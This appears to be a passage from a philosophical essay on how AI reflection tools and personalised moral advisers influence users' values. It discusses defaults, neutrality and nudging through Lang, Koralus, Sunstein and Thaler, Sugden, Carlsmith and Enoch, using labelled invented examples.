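If w is 0.1, the record is still 6.1 after six months, and the coach keeps urging her to give more than she now wants to. If w is 0.5, the record is down to 4.1. A low w would suit someone going through a selfish phase, and a high w would suit someone who had really changed, but the screen wouldn't show her which one the coach was using.

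Lang defends personalised advisers against the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's objection that they try to predict what a person must decide. Lang wants the adviser to learn the user's values by talking to her, and to keep one model of her as she is and another of the person she hopes to become. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat her host has cooked, and then says that the adviser has her values wrong. Lang sees three possible explanations: the models were wrong from the start, she has changed her mind, or she still holds the old values but denies them because they are hard to live by.

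To tell these apart, the adviser asks what she used to believe, what she felt when she heard its advice, and why this case differs from times when she met a demanding standard. The more sudden, important and poorly explained the change is, the more explanation the adviser requires. It can't stop her from eating the meat, but it won't update its picture of her until she gives some support for the change.

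This is a sensible answer to the problem of excuses, and much better than a fixed w, but it gives an advantage to people who are good at explaining themselves. Lang accepts that some people won't be able to say why they feel differently, and recommends that the adviser leave its models unchanged in unclear cases, which favors the older values. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong. Huck had the better values before he could defend them, and an adviser that waited for his reasons might have kept using his older values for a long time.

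Lang says that an adviser's ability to handle all this will "hinge on prior design choices and theoretical commitments made by human developers". A developer who thinks people mostly abandon ideals out of weakness will set a high bar for changes of mind, while one who thinks people mostly grow out of them will set a low bar. Both could describe the result as a coach that helps users become who they want to be.

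### Who sets what in four kinds of adviser

Existing and proposed systems divide these decisions between user and designer in different ways. Lang mentions two chatbots with built-in outlooks, Father Justin, which is Catholic, and DigiDan, which its makers trained on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2018) proposed a program that would advise its user according to moral criteria the user chose. The research organisation Rethink Priorities built the Moral Parliament Tool, in which several moral outlooks, or "worldviews", get seats in an imaginary parliament that divides money among charitable projects.

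| System | The user sets | The designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Father Justin, DigiDan | Which adviser to consult and what to ask | The creed, the training texts, the manner of speaking |
| Artificial moral advisor | The moral criteria | How the criteria turn into advice, which facts count as relevant |
| Moral Parliament Tool | How many seats each worldview gets, which method combines their views | The list of worldviews and their preset content, the list of methods |
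| Lang's personalised adviser | Values, aspirations and proposed changes to them | The test for accepting a change, any limits on which values it will serve |

The chatbots with a creed leave the least to the user. Lang thinks that people have little reason to pick one unless they already half agree with its creed, and that it will always respond to a user's doubts by defending that creed. However, everybody who opens Father Justin knows that the advice will be Catholic. Lang doubts that even an assistant that only asks questions could be completely open, since something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. A user would find it harder to discover what that is than to discover Father Justin's religion.

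Setting the criteria gives a user more control, but a criterion is often just a word. Lang quotes Giubilini and Savulescu's example of someone who gives an advisor utilitarian criteria, finds its advice too demanding and moves to a milder view. How demanding the advice is would depend partly on the programmer. A program that counted animals and people in the distant future might recommend giving away most of the user's income, while one that counted only people alive today might recommend giving less. A user who typed in the same word might therefore give up utilitarianism if they used the first program but keep it if they used the second.

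In a parliament, a lot depends on how the software combines the views. Suppose, with invented scores, that the woman gives 40 seats to family duty, 35 to impartial welfare and 25 to fairness. Each worldview rates three ways to use her money from 0 to 10:

| Worldview | Seats | All to parents | Split | All to malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family duty | 40 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Impartial welfare | 35 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
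| Fairness | 25 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

- If the worldview with the most seats decides alone, everything goes to her parents.
- If every seat votes for its favourite, malaria nets win by 60 to 40.
- If the software averages the scores by seats, the split wins with 5.65, against 5.25 for the nets and 4.75 for her parents.

Even after she has allocated the seats herself, each of the three outcomes is still possible. Rethink Priorities at least shows users the method and lets them change it, while the description of option C does neither. But most people who can say how much they care about family have no opinion on whether to average scores or count votes, so they would probably accept whichever method came first. The preset ratings also affect the outcome. If the nets were rated 5 instead of 7 on fairness, the split would rank highest on fairness, and her parents would win the vote with 40 seats to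 35 for the nets and 25 for the split.

Lang's adviser may also exclude some values, though it has no creed. To deal with users who hold repugnant values, Lang considers having it refuse to serve values far outside what people currently regard as acceptable, but admits that this would limit personalisation. A company would have to draw that line, and would then be deciding which values users may end up with as well as which procedures they can choose.

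### Letting users write their own procedure

The obvious response is to add a fifth option, a blank box where users describe how they want to reflect. Users could then request any procedure. For example, a Jesuit could paste in the steps of a spiritual exercise, and a therapist could ask for the kind of interview she uses with her clients.

Few others would write their own procedure in the blank box, and a few percent of users seems a generous guess. Very few free ChatGPT users chose a reasoning model when they had to pick it from a list, and writing a procedure is much more work. People are also less familiar with designing procedures than with basic moral questions. Gloor argues that they may therefore be better placed to form views on those questions than to design a sequence of experiments for examining their views. The woman, for example, has known her parents all her life but has probably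 never thought about whether a procedure should present facts before asking questions.

The people who used the box to write their own procedure would mostly have firm ideas about method, and many would have firm values too. Users with unsettled values and no opinion about how to reflect would be the least likely to write one, even though a procedure could change their values the most. The box would therefore help a small group a lot and leave the designer's influence over everyone else about the same. Some users could borrow a procedure that a church or university had written, if they knew where to look.

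Even users who write an instruction will usually leave most of the settings open. Suppose the woman types "Help me think about this honestly, and don't go easy on me." She has fixed only one of the six settings listed earlier, how hard the assistant pushes back. If each of the other five has three possible values, 3⁵ = 243 procedures fit her instruction. The assistant will fill in those five with whatever its training makes most likely. Two assistants could therefore follow her instruction faithfully, both asking tough questions, and still give her sessions that differ in most other ways.

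The assistant could ask her to be more specific, but then it chooses what to ask about. If it offers to play devil's advocate but never mentions when the session should end, she can accept or decline the offer, but the assistant will decide when to end. If it asks about everything, she faces a long menu again. It could also fill the gaps from her earlier sessions, but if she has only ever taken the default, it would be applying the default again and treating it as her own instructions.

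Lang thinks there is one setting users can't sensibly control, the adviser's rule for accepting or rejecting changes to their values. If a user could revise that rule too, the adviser would judge the revision by the old rule, and approving it would remove the authority the adviser had relied on to approve it. Lang calls such cases self-defeating.

That conclusion seems too strong. Many constitutions include an amendment procedure, and a legislature can use it to change the procedure itself. The old rule is in force until the new one replaces it, and the change doesn't make the earlier decision invalid. A user could likewise write, "If I change my mind, wait a month and ask me again", and later shorten the month to a week after waiting a month to confirm the change. Lang's argument does establish that some rule has to be in place before the first revision. A user can write that rule if she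 thinks of it, but otherwise she gets the developer's.

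## Is a neutral presentation possible?

A company criticised for its reflection menu can reply that every screen influences people. Some option has to come first in the list, and something has to happen when a user presses "continue" without choosing. If every layout influences users, it seems unfair to blame the company for influencing them. Whether this defence works depends on what a neutral screen would be, and on what follows if no screen can be neutral.

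### The cafeteria

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, made the best-known version of this argument. Cass Sunstein is a legal scholar and Richard Thaler an economist, and they were writing mainly about employers and governments. In their example, the director of a cafeteria notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put the food in some order, and the order will affect what people eat. She could decide in four ways:

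- put first whatever would make the customers best off, all things considered;
- choose the order at random;
- put first whatever would make the customers as obese as possible;
- give the customers what she thinks they would choose on their own.

Opponents of paternalism usually want people to get what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler reply that such a choice may not exist. If a customer takes whichever of salad and cake comes first, the cafeteria director can't find out what he would choose "on his own", because he always sees the food in some order. They dismiss random placement by asking rhetorically whether anyone would advocate it, and nobody would defend arranging the food to make people obese. They conclude that the director should arrange the food for her customers' good and leave the cake available for anyone who wants it.

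Libertarian paternalism is the view that institutions may nudge people towards their own good, provided people stay free to choose otherwise. Sunstein and Thaler apply their argument to cases where people have no firm preference. They don't claim that presentation can make people choose any option at all. Few customers would accept asparagus ice cream because it was the default, and no pension form will get ordinary workers to save 99% of their pay.

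Some of the evidence concerns moral questions. In one series of surveys, people's choices between life-saving programmes implied that saving one life today was worth as much as saving 45 lives in a hundred years. But most people who compared a death from pollution next year with one a hundred years from now called them equally bad. A government that wanted to follow the public's view of future generations would get different answers depending on how it asked the question.

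The director might try to stay neutral by not setting a default. Sunstein and Thaler consider an employer who makes every worker say yes or no to a pension plan. They regard this as still a decision by the employer, because some workers would rather not choose, and forcing them to implies that choosing is good for them. Requiring a choice also affected enrolment, which was higher than when workers had to opt in but lower than when they had to opt out. Similarly, a reflection screen that required users to choose a method would make a woman who came to think about her parents think about methods first.

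Their dismissal of random placement is too quick for a reflection menu. In the cafeteria, tossing a coin would waste a chance to help, because most people agree that salad is healthier than cake. Nobody knows which of the four reflection procedures would serve users best, so choosing the default at random may not waste such a chance. In the invented example with two procedures, 59.5% of users put family first when A was the default and 49% did when B was. If the company tossed a coin for each user, about 54% would put family first. Anyone who followed the default would still be influenced by it, but the company wouldn't have chosen the direction of that influence.

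### Four meanings of "neutral"

A neutral menu could be one that doesn't affect what people choose, one whose designer isn't trying to steer them, one that rests on no contested view of what is good for people, or one that treats all the options alike. A menu can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

A screen would have no effect only if it produced the same choices as a baseline with no presentation, but nobody chooses from a menu that isn't presented in some way. Researchers can only measure the difference between one screen and another. In the invented example, 35% of users take whatever is preselected, and there may be no fact about which procedure they would pick without a default.

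*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) argues that people like this 35% are less common than popular psychology books suggest. Researchers have to work hard to find framing effects that make a significant difference. Some of these effects shrink with practice. For example, people tend to value a thing more once they own it, but this tendency is weaker in experienced traders. For many choices, a designer could use any of a large number of equivalent wordings and get about the same result.

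This seems right for familiar choices, and Sunstein and Thaler would agree for a choice like ice cream. But first-time users of a reflection tool have no experience to draw on. A screen might not affect someone who has used all four procedures several times and knows which she likes, but it will probably affect many newcomers.

It is much easier for a designer to have no intention of steering users than to have no influence on them. A list in alphabetical order would put the briefing ahead of the coach, the dialogue and the panel, even if nobody wanted more people to choose it. But if the company learns that the top position gives the briefing an extra three percentage points, leaving it there becomes a decision. Software can also steer users without any person intending it. If the company lets an automated system keep whichever layout gets the most users to finish a session, procedures that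 unsettle people may gradually move down the list.

A designer can hardly choose a default without relying on a view of the good that thoughtful people dispute. The cafeteria director needs only to believe that health matters. But a designer who preselects the briefing because it is best for users must think they mostly lack facts. One who preselects the dialogue for that reason must think they mostly lack clarity about their own reasons, and one who preselects the coach must think they mostly fail to live up to their ideals.

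The designer could preselect whichever procedure is easiest to stop, since nearly everyone wants to be able to leave. A user who follows a demanding spiritual discipline might still object that stopping when reflection gets uncomfortable ruins it. But fewer people would have grounds to object to this default than to one based on a full theory of good reflection, so it would at least be closer to neutral.

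A menu can favor some options even when they all have the same layout. Each procedure could have two lines of description in the same type, with no default and a shuffled order. The designer would still have to decide what counts as one option, and listing three kinds of dialogue separately would give dialogue three places on the menu. Two lines also tell a user most of what she needs to know about a briefing but very little about a panel of simulated viewpoints. Procedures that the designer leaves off the menu get no description.

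Presenting options equally can even increase a screen's effect on what users choose. If 40% of users pick at random among four equally prominent procedures, each procedure gets 10% of all users from random picks. A harsh style of questioning that suited only 2% of people would then get five times as many users as it should, before counting anyone who chose it deliberately. A designer who wanted to protect undecided users would make that style less prominent, and so would no longer be presenting the options equally.

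### From influence to steering

Even if some influence is unavoidable, it doesn't follow that the influence should be paternalistic. Kelly makes this objection in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice*, using Sunstein and Thaler's own definition of a paternalistic policy as one that tries to make the choosers better off. In their later book, *Nudge*, one of the cafeteria director's options is to feature food from the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, which would influence customers without trying to help them.

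Kelly adds that good intentions don't settle the matter either. Suppose the director can feature either sea bass flown in from Chile, which is better for her customers' hearts, or a local egg salad, which is better for the environment. Psychological research on placement shows that whichever dish she puts first will sell more, but it doesn't supply the moral standard she needs to decide whether she should care more about her customers or about everyone else.

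A designer who cared about malaria might preselect the factual briefing in a company's reflection menu because the briefing's figures lead people to give more abroad. Sunstein and Thaler call this kind of steering "libertarian benevolence" when it helps vulnerable third parties, and they discuss it for organ donation and charitable giving at work. It seems more troubling in a reflection menu, because the user believes she is finding out what she values, while the designer has set up the menu to produce donations.

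The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object to the intention behind nudges. Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, quotes their claim that nudges threaten liberty insofar as they try to weaken a person's "control over her own deliberation". They also find something paternalistic in policies that exploit people's "psychological foibles for their own benefit", in a passage quoted by the blogger Jason Collins in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018). People can refrain from trying to get around others' judgement even though they can't avoid influencing them. The objection therefore denies that unavoidable influence makes deliberate steering acceptable, without disputing the premises of the cafeteria argument.

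A designer's intention matters partly because people who want a result keep working towards it. If users began to skip a preselected dialogue, a designer who had made it the default by accident would probably leave the screen alone, but one who wanted users in that dialogue would reword the description, move the button and try again. Two screens that have the same effect on the first day might therefore have very different effects a year later.

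In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) replies to critics that people fully retain their agency because they remain free to choose, and that they always exercise it within some choice architecture. The first point is stronger when users notice the other options. The second is true, but it doesn't answer Hausman and Welch, who object to attempts to exploit people rather than to the existence of layouts.

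The two sides have since moved closer together. In a passage from *The Ethics of Influence* (2016) that Koralus quotes, Sunstein accepts that some nudges have illicit ends and says that officials should be transparent and avoid manipulation. Hausman (2018) describes cases in which paternalistic policy is an attractive option. Both would probably prefer a default that a company openly explained to one that worked only if users didn't notice it.

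Another objection to libertarian paternalism is that giving people more choice may conflict with getting them to choose better. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell raised this against Sunstein and Thaler in *Libertarian Paternalism Is an Oxymoron* (2005). For example, a designer convinced that the briefing was best could get more users to complete it by asking "Are you sure?" three times whenever they tried to leave, but this would make them less free.

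Sunstein and Thaler accept that there is no sharp line here. Opting out can require anything from one click to paying a heavy fine, and they generally want it to be easy. In *The Storrs Lectures*, on behavioural economics, Sunstein (2013) still prefers nudges as the usual response to people's mistakes but doesn't rule out stronger forms of paternalism. This concedes part of Mitchell's point, because welfare can then override freedom of choice when the two conflict. A company that promised its users control over how they reflect would have to give freedom more weight than Sunstein does.

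The economist Glen Whitman suspects that describing paternalism as inevitable is itself a framing effect. In *The Rise of the New Paternalism*, he notes that Sunstein and Thaler could have proposed setting defaults according to customary expectations instead of people's welfare, or stressed that many decisions need no default. An official who is asked only which kind of paternalism to adopt will naturally think it is his job to adopt some.

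Whitman also doubts that planners know enough. When a man plans to diet and then eats cake, his behaviour shows that his preferences conflict, but not which of them is correct. Planners tend to side with the calm and patient self, and Whitman thinks this is because they share that self's preferences, which society also approves of. Thaler replied that he and Sunstein want people to be better off by their own judgment, and joked that his and Sunstein's tastes differ too much for them to agree on what to push anyway.

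The joke is a fair answer to the charge that they want to impose their own tastes, but it doesn't settle which of a person's conflicting preferences should count. That question is harder for a reflection menu. With the dieter, planners can at least follow the rule of favoring what the dieter wants when calm. But the woman might be calm, patient and well rested after either a dialogue or a briefing, and still reach different conclusions about how much to give her parents.

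Planners also have their own incentives. Whitman borrows an example from Bruce Yandle, who observed that Baptists supported Prohibition because they disapproved of alcohol, while bootleggers supported it because they made money selling alcohol illegally. Similarly, an ethicist at an AI company might favour the dialogue because it makes people think, while the sales team might favour it because it keeps users on the app. The ethicist's reasons would appear in the announcement, and it would be hard to tell whose reasons had led to the decision.

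Sunstein grants much of this in the Storrs lectures. He thinks the strongest objections to paternalism concern welfare, not autonomy, and he lists several that are close to Whitman's. Officials may ignore differences between people, stop people from learning for themselves, give in to private interests and make the same mistakes as everybody else. He answers that these worries are too abstract when paternalism is optional, because they rest on assumptions that may be false in a particular case. He and Thaler had earlier argued that the right to opt out protects people from confused or badly motivated planners.

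This answer works well for pensions, where researchers can check how much people saved, but less well for reflection procedures. Hardly anyone has evidence about which procedure helps, and opting out protects users only if they can recognise a bad default. Competition may not protect them either. Sunstein himself says that companies that exploit people's mistakes sometimes lose out in the market, but that companies that don't sometimes lose out to rivals that profit from those mistakes.

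The economist Robert Sugden would relieve the designer of the duty to judge what is good for users. Sugden (2008), in *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*, disputes the claim that somebody has to pick among a person's conflicting preferences. His alternative looks only at people's opportunities. As Thoma (2020) explains it, people become better off whenever they get a strictly larger set of options. If S and T are sets of options:

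if S ⊂ T, then T is better than S

By this standard, adding a conversation with a relative to the four procedures would be an improvement whatever users chose, and the designer wouldn't need a theory of good reflection to see this. Sugden's *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship* (2018) argues that competitive markets give people every feasible opportunity for voluntary exchange that they collectively want to use, because entrepreneurs look for such opportunities. Several companies competing to offer new procedures might therefore serve users better than one company trying to find the best default.

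The criterion doesn't help choose a layout, though. Two screens with the same four procedures and different defaults offer the same opportunities, so it gives no reason to prefer either, and the company still has to use one of them. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that "No website lacks a design." Sugden answers the claim that influence should serve the chooser's good, but not the claim that influence is unavoidable.

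People who want to reflect may be an awkward case for Sugden's account. Christian Schubert objected that some people want to restrict their future opportunities in order to develop themselves. Sugden replied in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that such preferences are less common than Schubert suggests, and that his own account leaves room for self-development. These preferences may be more common among people who open a reflection tool. Someone might want an AI coach she can't dismiss for a month because she knows she will want to dismiss it after a week.

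### Nudging by AI

Koralus is mainly concerned with nudging by AI systems, but he begins by questioning what Sunstein means by choice architecture, since Sunstein includes things that no person designed, such as a steep hill or a romantic moon. Koralus compares this to saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities, when many old cities grew gradually without a plan. If choice architecture includes everything that affects a choice, then it is inevitable by definition, but that does not justify designing it deliberately.

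The distinction matters to Koralus because he thinks unplanned systems are better at correcting themselves. Market prices and scientific knowledge come from large numbers of people who respond to what they learn. A nudge depends on somebody's model of how the world works, and the model may go out of date. Automatic enrolment in a pension may help people today, but if the economy changes, those who never had to think about saving may be slow to adapt.

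This idea is hard to apply to a single company's screen, which can't grow like an old city because somebody has to write it. It applies better to the whole range of assistants people use. If millions of people all learned to reflect through one assistant's style of dialogue, few would discover that another method suited them better, and the company would have few comparisons to learn from. Many assistants with different menus would produce more of the variety Koralus values, even if somebody had planned each one.

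Nudges that suit people on average can miss the people who need them. Koralus cites research in which warning labels on sugary drinks had a small effect on people with poor self-control and a larger effect on people who had no such problem and disliked the labels. Sunstein has suggested that AI could help by tailoring nudges to each person. Koralus answers that tailoring makes it harder to hold anybody responsible. If one person sees a warning and her neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to argue about. In the extreme case, they would share only a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which he thinks would be about as useful as a cookie banner.

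This loss of oversight could matter even if the company never abused its position. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* sets out a similar objection about governments. The objection is that nudges are too inconspicuous for citizens to control properly, so a wide power to nudge gives the state uncontrolled power over people. A company that could quietly change how its assistant describes each procedure to each user would hold this sort of power too. Good intentions would make the company less likely to misuse the power but wouldn't enable anyone else to check.

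Koralus also points out that people partly discover their values by making decisions. An assistant that helped with a very wide range of decisions could therefore shape the standards by which people judge their options, including the option of using the assistant. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits the experiment by Shi and colleagues in which talking to an AI made people more likely to choose an AI for their next conversation. The concern applies especially directly to a reflection tool, because its purpose is to change how people judge things.

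Koralus wants AI that helps people cope with the decisions of modern life while leaving the judgements to them. He doesn't conclude that people should do without defaults or AI, since they already face more decisions than anybody can examine, and a person who tried to examine them all would get nothing done.

### Can questions be neutral?

His model for this is philosophy as Socrates practised it. Suppose a man believes that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it and she has good reason to. Someone then asks him about a woman who looks at her watch at noon and sees that it shows noon, without realising that it has stopped. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most people say that she doesn't know the time. If the man now gives up his definition, the new view is his own, no matter who thought of the question.

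Koralus describes the aim of such questioning as "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever of an appropriate range of questions the person considered. Let J be her present judgement, Q the range of questions, and J_q the judgement she would make after seriously considering question q. She is in equilibrium relative to Q if:

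J_q = J for every q in Q

A nudge can be objectionable even if it contains only true information. In Koralus's example, a man in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables from a delivery app, and would still choose them if he thought about it for longer. A large banner showing today's most popular dish makes him worry about missing out, so he orders that dish instead. He wouldn't endorse this worry as a reason if he considered it, so the banner has moved him from a judgement that was in equilibrium (stable under further thought) to one that isn't.

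An AI that supported equilibrium would act like a good philosophy tutor. It would make sure that the user faced the central questions about a topic and couldn't hold a view simply by ignoring them, but it wouldn't try to win the user over to its own view. They might still disagree at the end without either having failed. This would be a more ambitious version of option A, the dialogue.

The outcome then depends on what is in Q. Suppose the woman plans to give most of her spare money to her parents. One assistant asks what her parents gave up for her, what they are afraid of, and whether a paid carer could replace her visits. She keeps her plan. Another assistant asks how many children the same money would protect from malaria, and whether she would want a stranger to favour his own parents in the same way. She changes her plan. Neither assistant argued for anything, and each could say that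 she had answered freely.

Koralus could object that the first assistant had left out questions that matter. But somebody has to decide which questions matter, and he accepts that no inquiry can settle this completely, because it too would have to leave some out. He also thinks unlimited questioning leads to scepticism and paralysis, so the assistant can't ask everything. In practice he relies on communities that seek the truth together and develop a shared sense of which questions are important. Users could choose which communities' questions their AI drew on.

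This moves the problem to another menu. A Jesuit community and a utilitarian one would share some questions about giving, but not all, and the woman would have to choose between lists she hadn't tried. A company would also have to decide which communities to include and which to suggest first.

Lang had a related reason for doubting that advisers can be "value-open". Something has to determine which questions they raise. Koralus concedes nearly as much about human tutors, saying that a tutor's own view "will certainly guide" the questions the student explores and that the tutor will at least raise the questions that view answers best. A tutor who thought morality should be impartial would therefore make sure the woman thought about malaria. She could still choose her parents, but she would have to do so in answer to the tutor's questions.

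Results from the moral dilemma in the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment give some evidence that questions alone can affect people's conclusions. This influence isn't a fault, since an assistant that had no effect on anyone's judgement would be useless for reflection. But a company can't accurately describe a Socratic assistant as having no influence.

Asking questions also rests on a contested view of the good, since it assumes that a conviction is better for having survived questions. Many philosophers would accept that, but a religious user might think that some commitments are worth keeping precisely because she doesn't reopen them. An assistant that asks questions can be neutral in the sense of not trying to steer people towards a particular answer, and it has a better claim to this meaning of neutrality than to the other three.

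Questions have an advantage over defaults because the user can see them. If the assistant asks about malaria, she can explain why the question is beside the point, whereas a preselected option gives her nothing to answer. She can't object to questions the assistant never asks, but another adviser can ask them. If her plan survived the best questions from a tutor who believed in family duty and one who believed in impartial welfare, she would have better reason to regard it as her own than if she had talked to only one of them.

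### Size, direction and purpose

Sunstein and Thaler are right that a company with a reflection menu will influence how some users reflect, but some ways of doing so are better than others, and the company can choose among them. The earlier guesses were that a default moves the share of users who pick a procedure by 25 percentage points and that first place in the list moves it by about 3. If the procedures differ by 30 points in the share of people they lead to put family first, the default changes that share among all users by 7.5 points, and first place changes it by 0.9. Among ten million users, that is 750,000 people for the default and 90,000 for first place.

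A company can also choose which procedure to favour, or leave that to chance, and it can choose the purpose of the default. Two companies might preselect the same dialogue, one because its users later said it had helped them and the other because it sold more subscriptions. Their screens would look the same, but if a shorter procedure turned out to help people more, only the first company would have a reason to switch.

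A user who complains about a default can therefore ask why the company chose that screen over another it could have used, without asking for a screen that has no influence. The cafeteria director can answer a similar complaint by saying that salad is better for people than cake. The company would also need some standard by which its default was better than the alternatives.

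## By what standard could a designer pick the default?

To defend its default, a company needs a claim about what is better for users, comparable to "salad is better for people than cake". In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein want to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". This standard seems suited to a reflection tool because it defers to the user and spares the designer from deciding what is good for her, but it doesn't specify which of her judgments counts. She may judge one way before she reflects and another way afterwards, and she might have judged a third way if she had reflected differently.

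### Which judgement counts

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explains that the aim of a nudge is people's welfare and that their own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it. He asks whether to use the judgements people make before the nudge, the ones they make after it, or the ones they would make with full information and no biases.

Often it makes no difference whether a designer goes by what people approve of before a nudge or after it. Luke has heart disease, forgets his pills and is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. Sunstein compares this kind of nudge to a satnav, which finds a better route but leaves the destination to the driver. Ted wants to stop smoking but can't manage it until the pictures of sick people on cigarette packets upset him so much that he quits. Both men would approve of the nudge beforehand and afterwards.

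In harder cases, people have no settled preference, or the nudge changes the one they had. Suppose a default puts Mary in a "Bronze" health plan, which is cheap but covers less. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had put her in a "Gold" plan, which costs and covers more, she would have liked that one too. She will judge herself better off with whichever plan she gets.

Someone choosing a reflection procedure for the first time is probably more like Mary than Luke. Patients in the first advance-directive trial were also about equally satisfied whichever default they received. Sunstein accepts that his test can't show which of Mary's plans is better, though it would still rule out a plan she hated. To choose between plans she would like, he would investigate her welfare directly or look at what informed people actively choose.

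Welfare is easier to study for health plans, because researchers can compare people's bills and health. A reflection procedure might leave someone less comfortable but more honest with herself, and people disagree about how much each is worth. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing experiences, where people might be happy with whatever they chose. They think measures of welfare might settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the goods can be compared.

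Sugden objects that Mary's approval may not even last. In his reply to Sunstein, *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), he discusses Thomas, a patient who agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses the benefits. Shortly before surgery, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. His judgement depends on the context, so the doctor can't use it to decide which context to put him in. Similarly, the woman deciding between her parents and foreign charities might approve of the dialogue when it ends, then read figures about malaria the next morning and wish she had started with the briefing.

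Sugden's earlier paper, *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their standard. One applies widely but no longer works as a rejection of paternalism. The other makes better sense of the claim that people want what the nudge gives them, but applies to far fewer cases. Sugden accepts the standard for people like Ted, who know they have a problem with self-control, but doubts there are many such people.

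Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, and 70% said yes. Sugden replies that even a minor issue would justify a yes, and that the question began with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count people who choose to restrict themselves, and cites a betting firm with 2.7 million online users, who locked about 3,000 accounts a week using its "panic button". A reflection tool could use similar evidence. If a user says at the start that she always avoids hard questions and wants help to stop, the designer has a good reason to preselect a demanding dialogue for her. However, most users won't provide such useful information.

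### Why the designer can't ask in advance

When people's earlier and later judgements conflict, a designer could use the judgement they would make after thinking carefully. Ludwig and colleagues proposed a standard like this for decisions such as choosing a credit card, but it helps less when the decision is how to think.

The procedure is supposed to produce the woman's considered judgement about her values. To find out in advance which procedure she would endorse after reflection, the designer would have to pick a procedure and have her reflect with it.

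Write E(p) for the procedure a person would endorse after using procedure p. A designer might look for a procedure that people endorse after using it:

E(p) = p

If E(A) = A and E(B) = B, the dialogue and the briefing both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. If E(A) = B and E(B) = A, neither passes. The test is most helpful if people endorse the same procedure whichever one they used, so that E(A), E(B), E(C) and E(D) all equal B. A company could look for this pattern by randomly assigning users to procedures and asking them afterwards which one they would want. This pattern would be good evidence for B over the other three, but not over procedures missing from the menu.

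### Three ways to justify a procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways to justify preferring one reflection procedure to another. He wants a procedure whose result would settle what is valuable for a person, which is more than a company needs. But a company that called its default the best way to reflect would face similar problems.

A designer could justify the procedure without reference to the person's attitudes. Carlsmith thinks the most promising candidate is full information, because it corrects straightforward mistakes. A man who takes his puppy to the park to make it happy would stop if he learned that the puppy was a robot with no feelings. But more facts may not resolve conflicts between desires, as with the woman who wanted her co-worker to fail.

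Full information would also require a mind very different from a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing around tiny machines. It can't explain why this is good, but it says making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has understood something precious or turned into an alien. Adding other requirements, such as empathy or a calm mood, introduces value judgements. If no truth about values exists apart from the procedure, a designer can't justify requiring calm by saying that calm people see that truth better than angry ones.

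Another way is to use whichever procedure the person already trusts. This fits the idea of user choice best, but she may be as undecided about procedures as about everything else. It also gives her opinions about procedures authority over her other values. If she trusts the panel of simulated viewpoints but learns that it would lead her to stop supporting her parents, she might reasonably conclude that the panel is flawed. Other people might trust a procedure that fixed their beliefs early and kept them permanently ignorant.

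The remaining option is for the designer to pick the procedure the user would choose if she were already idealised. This is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. It isn't enough that people endorse a procedure after going through it, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well believe that the brainwashing had enlightened him. The designer could add a check, such as having ten copies of the person examine each step for a thousand years, but it isn't clear why ten copies are enough or who would check the copies.

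Because of these problems, Carlsmith thinks hypothetical selves have authority over a person only if she grants it. That view supports leaving the choice to the user, but a company can't use it to decide what should happen when an undecided user presses "continue".

### Why approval afterwards is weak evidence

Whether users are glad they used the default is a weak standard for choosing it, though a company will be tempted to ask them. Users judge a procedure by values it helped to form, so the woman will probably be glad she used the dialogue or the briefing, whichever way it moves her.

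In *Transformative Experience* (2014), for example, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire and asks friends and family for advice. All of them have already become vampires, and they say it is amazing. They know what it is like, but they are judging it as vampires. Sunstein uses the ending of George Orwell's *1984*, in which the defeated hero loves Big Brother, to raise a similar worry.

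Suppose a designer thinks a procedure is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 90% of users would approve of a good procedure and 85% would approve of a bad one that changed their values to suit it. One user's approval would then raise the chance that the procedure is good from 50% to 51%, while one user's regret would lower it to 40%. Regret is stronger evidence because the procedure would usually have prevented it. A bigger survey would help only if the designer knew what approval rate to expect from a bad procedure.

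### Whether to idealise at all

A designer could go by what users want now instead of their considered judgements. The philosopher David Enoch argues that people who think a person's desires determine what is good for her have no good reason to use her idealised desires rather than her actual ones. Sobel (2009) sets out Enoch's case and replies to it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*.

Enoch's main comparison is with replacing a watch's battery, which makes sense because there is a correct time that the watch might fail to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery couldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, informing a person seems to improve her desires only if there is already a fact about what is good for her, independent of what she wants. But her actual desires are a poor guide, since she may desperately want to marry a high-school sweetheart who would make her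 miserable. Enoch therefore thinks the view must either accept bad answers or give up the idea that desires settle what is good for her. His argument doesn't rule out openly proposing to revise the ordinary idea of value.

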